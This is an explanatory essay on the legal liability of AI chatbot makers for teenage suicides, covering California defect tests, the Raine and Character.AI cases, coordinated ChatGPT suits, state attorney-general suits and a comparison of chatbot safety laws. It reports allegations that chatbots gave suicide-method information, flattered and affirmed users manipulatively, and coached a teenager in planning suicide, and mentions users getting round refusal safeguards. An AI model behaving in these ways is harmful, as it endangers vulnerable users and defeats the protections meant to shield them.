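
California courts use two tests for a defective design. Under the first, a product is defective if it is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect when people use it in a reasonably foreseeable way. The Raines rely on this idea, according to *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026). Under the second, a design is defective if its risks outweigh its benefits. A jury can consider how serious and likely the harm was, whether a safer design was feasible at the time, how much that design would have cost, and how much less useful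 it would have made the product.

Neither test requires the user to have followed the instructions. Manufacturers must allow for misuse they could reasonably foresee, and misuse usually defeats a claim completely only if it was too unusual to foresee. Otherwise, a jury can find the product defective and the user partly at fault, and reduce the damages for that fault. The jury would judge a teenager's conduct by what is reasonable for someone of that age and experience.

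By this standard, misuse seems weak as a complete defence to a claim about self-harm safeguards. Companies train chatbots to withhold method information because some of the people who ask for it are at risk, and those people have an obvious reason to hide it. Wei and colleagues had shown by 2023 that the wording of a request could defeat refusal training. OpenAI's terms of use prohibit bypassing safeguards, but this also shows that the company expected some users to try.

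OpenAI has better arguments on two other points. One is that no known training method stops every bad reply. If every successful workaround counted as a defect, a company could avoid liability only by excluding teenagers or refusing to discuss suicide, which would deprive many of them of safe information and support. The test that weighs risks against benefits answers this objection, because the family would lose if OpenAI showed that its design was worth the remaining risk. The Raines' point about copyright filters suggests that a safer design was available. However, those filters can compare text with an original, which isn't possible with distress, so the same technology might have worked less well for self-harm.

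The family also has to prove that a defect in ChatGPT was a substantial factor in Adam's death, though it need not have been the only cause. Suicide usually has several causes, and OpenAI will point to the risk factors that Adam described. Studies of short suicidal crises and access to means make it plausible that method information can contribute to a death, but they can't show what would have happened to a particular person without it.

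Under AB 316, a California law in force since January 2026, a company that developed or used an AI system can't escape liability by arguing that the system caused the harm autonomously. The company can still dispute causation and argue that other people were at fault.

### The Character.AI ruling and settlements

Product liability law applies only if a chatbot counts as a product. If a court treated it as a service, or its replies as protected speech, the families would lose some of their strongest claims. According to a George Mason University presentation (2026), product liability law is well developed, and courts have sometimes awarded punitive damages under it.

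An early ruling on this question came in a case against the companion app Character.AI. Megan Garcia sued the company in October 2024 after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, died. In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway, of the federal court in Orlando, Florida, allowed most of the case to proceed. She treated the app as a product where the claims concerned its design rather than the ideas its characters expressed. She also declined, at that stage, to hold that the chatbot's output was speech protected by the First Amendment.

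Google also had to remain in the case, as did Character.AI's two founders. According to Tech Justice Law, a nonprofit that represented Garcia, the judge ruled that the complaint adequately alleged that Google had given Character.AI significant help and knew of the product's dangers. Rulings at this stage assume that the plaintiff's allegations are true, so the judge did not find that the product was defective.

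In January 2026, Character.AI, its founders and Google agreed to settle with Garcia and several other families on undisclosed terms. The settlements may have compensated the families and saved them from a trial, but they meant that no jury decided whether the design was defective or how much a user's own conduct matters. Judge Conway's reasoning may persuade the California judge in the Raine case, but it doesn't bind him.

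### The coordinated California cases

The Raine case is now part of a larger proceeding. Fortune (2025) reported that two legal organisations filed seven more suits against OpenAI in November 2025, on behalf of six adults and one 17-year-old. Four of the seven had died by suicide. The suits claim that OpenAI released GPT-4o too early, despite internal warnings that it was psychologically manipulative and too eager to agree with users.

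San Francisco Superior Court's *Order Re: Petition for Coordination* (2026) brought 12 cases together in February, including the Raines'. OpenAI supported coordination, but the Raines opposed it. The order paused all 12 cases until the court system assigned a judge to manage them. Lawyers for the other families had argued that the cases shared the same defendants, the same product and many of the same questions. They blamed features such as a memory for intimate details, human-like mannerisms and a tendency to affirm whatever a user felt. Users encounter these features when using ChatGPT as OpenAI designed it, so misuse is a less obvious defense to this part of the claims.

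The proceeding began with twelve cases, but OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) said that the plaintiffs' lawyers intended to file more and that it expected these to join. OpenAI also asked people to reserve judgement, saying that early filings often leave out relevant circumstances. In August, Judge Ethan Schulman approved a team of lawyers to lead the plaintiffs' side, according to MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026). Microsoft is also a defendant. Tech Justice Law and its partners filed four more suits in October and expected them to join the proceeding.

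These steps settle who runs the litigation and where. Courthouse News' *OpenAI can't duck federal claims over murder-suicide tied to ChatGPT* reported that a federal judge has also let a separate case about an adult user continue alongside a similar one in state court. The judge ruled on the overlap between the cases, not on whether ChatGPT was at fault.

### Cases in which nobody describes a workaround

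One of the October suits concerns Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old from Lebanon who died by suicide. His family's lawyers say he had no history of mental health problems, and that ChatGPT led him, without his asking, into philosophical conversations that left him hopeless about his future. They argue its safeguards were inadequate for someone his age (Tech Justice Law, 2026). His father, Charbel Habib, questions why OpenAI should engage with children at all.

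The lawyers' summary does not describe Mathias asking for method information or trying to get round a safeguard. If the evidence matches the summary, OpenAI would have little basis for a misuse defence, and the case would depend much more on causation. Charbel Habib told KQED (*Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight to a San Francisco Courtroom*, 2026) that words for human flourishing came up 32 times in three sessions. The count indicates how much of the conversation concerned flourishing, but not how it affected Mathias. A filter for method information would probably not have flagged these chats. A suitable safeguard would have detected a teenager's growing hopelessness over weeks and brought in another person.

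A North Carolina couple are suing Google, alleging that it negligently provided a dangerous version of Gemini on school-issued Chromebooks. They say that their 13-year-old daughter became obsessed with the chatbot and that it coached her in planning suicide, according to Law360's *Google Sued Over Claims Its School AI Fueled Suicide Plot*. The suit raises the question of who controls the product. Common Dreams' *'Should Terrify All of Us'* (2026) reported the case in early November, and the case has since moved to a federal court in California. No court has ruled on the allegations.

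If the girl got access through a school computer, as her parents say, Google could hardly argue that it didn't expect a 13-year-old to use the chatbot there. Schools usually manage the accounts on these computers, so her parents may not have been able to change the chatbot's settings or receive alerts. Other parents can ask their child's school whether a chatbot is switched on, whether the school can turn it off, and who sees warnings about a pupil.

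### Nine states sue OpenAI

Florida sued OpenAI and Altman on 1 June 2026. The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) opens by citing the company's web page for parents. On 14 October, Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia filed separate but coordinated suits.

In *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, Bernard and Hendrix (2026) explain that the eight October suits mainly accuse OpenAI of claiming its products were safe when they were harmful. The states emphasise claims made to parents and harm to children, including failures to discourage suicide. They also allege that OpenAI collected children's data without proper consent and did too little to find out which users were children. Many of the arguments resemble those that states made over social media against Meta, which reached a settlement in August.

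A state that sues over misleading claims generally has to show that OpenAI misled the public about safety, but does not have to prove that ChatGPT caused a particular death. This makes it much less useful for the company to argue that a teenager got around ChatGPT's safeguards. Several of the complaints say the safeguards are easy to get around, and if that is true, OpenAI will find it harder to defend having promised parents that ChatGPT was safe. The drawback is that a state could win without any court deciding what a safe reply to a suicidal teenager should contain.

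### What the laws require

Unlike lawsuits, which follow harm, legislation can set duties in advance. California's companion-chatbot law, SB 243, took effect in January 2026, and New York's equivalent took effect in November 2025. The table compares them with the main rules elsewhere and with the GUARD Act, a bill Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in the US Congress in October 2025.

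| Law | General chatbots | Method information | Referral | Minors | Reporting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California: SB 243 | Arguably, if they can meet social needs and sustain a relationship | Protocol to prevent suicide and self-harm content | Crisis service, when a user expresses suicidal thoughts or self-harm | Reminders every three hours; limits on sexual content | Annual from July 2027 |
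| New York: AI companion law | Only if designed to simulate a human-like relationship | No specific rule | Crisis service, when the system detects suicidal thoughts or self-harm | No separate rules | None |
| US Congress: GUARD Act, as introduced | Yes, for age checks and disclosures | No specific rule; fines for chatbots that encourage suicide or self-harm | General notice to consult a professional | Ban on AI companions | None |
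| EU: AI Act | Yes | No specific rule; ban on seriously harmful manipulation | None | Ban on exploiting vulnerability due to age | Serious incidents involving the most powerful models |
| UK: Online Safety Act | Partly | Services covered must keep instructions away from children | Official codes recommend it for large search services | Yes | Transparency reports from the largest services |
| Australia: online safety codes | Yes, depending on risk | Limits on minors' access to self-harm material | Mainly for search engines | Age checks for riskier services | To the regulator, on request |

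Whether a teenager gets any protection depends on the definitions in the first column. California's is based on what a chatbot can do, so it could well include ChatGPT. New York's is based on what the company designed the system to do, and it exempts systems designed and marketed mainly for research, technical help or efficiency. A company could argue that this exemption covers its general chatbot, even if a teenager regularly confides in it.

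The UK has a similar gap. The Online Safety Act requires services to protect children from content that gives instructions for suicide or self-harm, a more specific requirement than those in the American laws. But it was written for search engines and services where users share content. A chatbot that neither searches the web nor lets users share what it produces may fall outside it. In February 2026 the British government announced plans to apply the Act's rules on illegal content to all chatbots.

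Some laws and bills address the dispute over misuse and defects. The AI LEAD Act, a bill introduced in the US Senate in September 2025, would classify AI systems as products and let people sue developers over defective design or inadequate warnings. In the EU, the revised Product Liability Directive applies to products put on the market after 9 December 2026. It counts software as a product, covers medically recognised psychological harm, and requires courts to consider reasonably foreseeable use. Courts may still reduce damages if the injured person was partly at fault. The directive's introductory text excludes information as such from its definition of a product, so companies may argue that a harmful reply is information and not a software defect.

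SB 243 allows people harmed by a violation to sue for their losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater. Only the attorney general can enforce New York's law on AI companions, with penalties of up to $15,000 a day.

### Duties that miss the failures

The California and New York laws require a referral but don't specify what a chatbot should do when a user declines it. In tests, chatbots almost always made a first referral, but many stopped trying after the user refused once. A chatbot that stops there could still meet the referral duty in both states. OpenAI says ChatGPT referred Adam Raine to help more than 100 times. If so, a duty to refer would not by itself have prevented what his parents allege.

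California's reporting rule may make this problem harder to see. Companies will have to report how many crisis referrals they issued in the previous year, along with their protocols for dealing with suicidal thoughts. If two companies each report 10,000 referrals, one may have referred 10,000 people once and then dropped the subject, while the other referred 1,000 people ten times each. The total also doesn't show how many people at risk received no referral or whether anyone got help.

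The referral duties also begin too late for many teenagers. California's applies only once a user expresses suicidal thoughts or self-harm, so a chatbot that misses indirect signs of risk may never trigger it. New York requires reasonable efforts to detect such expressions, but a teenager may give only scattered signs of distress. Both laws name crisis services, but neither requires a chatbot to suggest talking to a trusted adult, who may be able to reach the teenager sooner.

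California's extra protections for minors apply only when the company knows a user is a minor. A company that makes little effort to estimate ages therefore has to give those protections to fewer users. A better rule would also apply when the company has good reason to think the user is under 18, for example because the user has said so.

The duty to prevent suicide and self-harm content comes closest to addressing method information, but its wording could lead a cautious company to end every conversation about suicide, even when a teenager is asking for help. Lawmakers could avoid this by specifically prohibiting method information and stating that chatbots may discuss feelings, warning signs and treatment. The British and Australian rules are more precise about harmful material but give less guidance on what a chatbot should offer instead.

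Regulators could also require companies to publish results from tests that use realistic conversations, including long ones and some in which a simulated teenager declines help. The results would need to show how often the chatbot withheld information about self-harm methods throughout the conversation, asked what made getting help difficult, and suggested someone else who could help. Regulators would have to keep the test conversations secret and change them regularly, because companies could otherwise train their models to pass.
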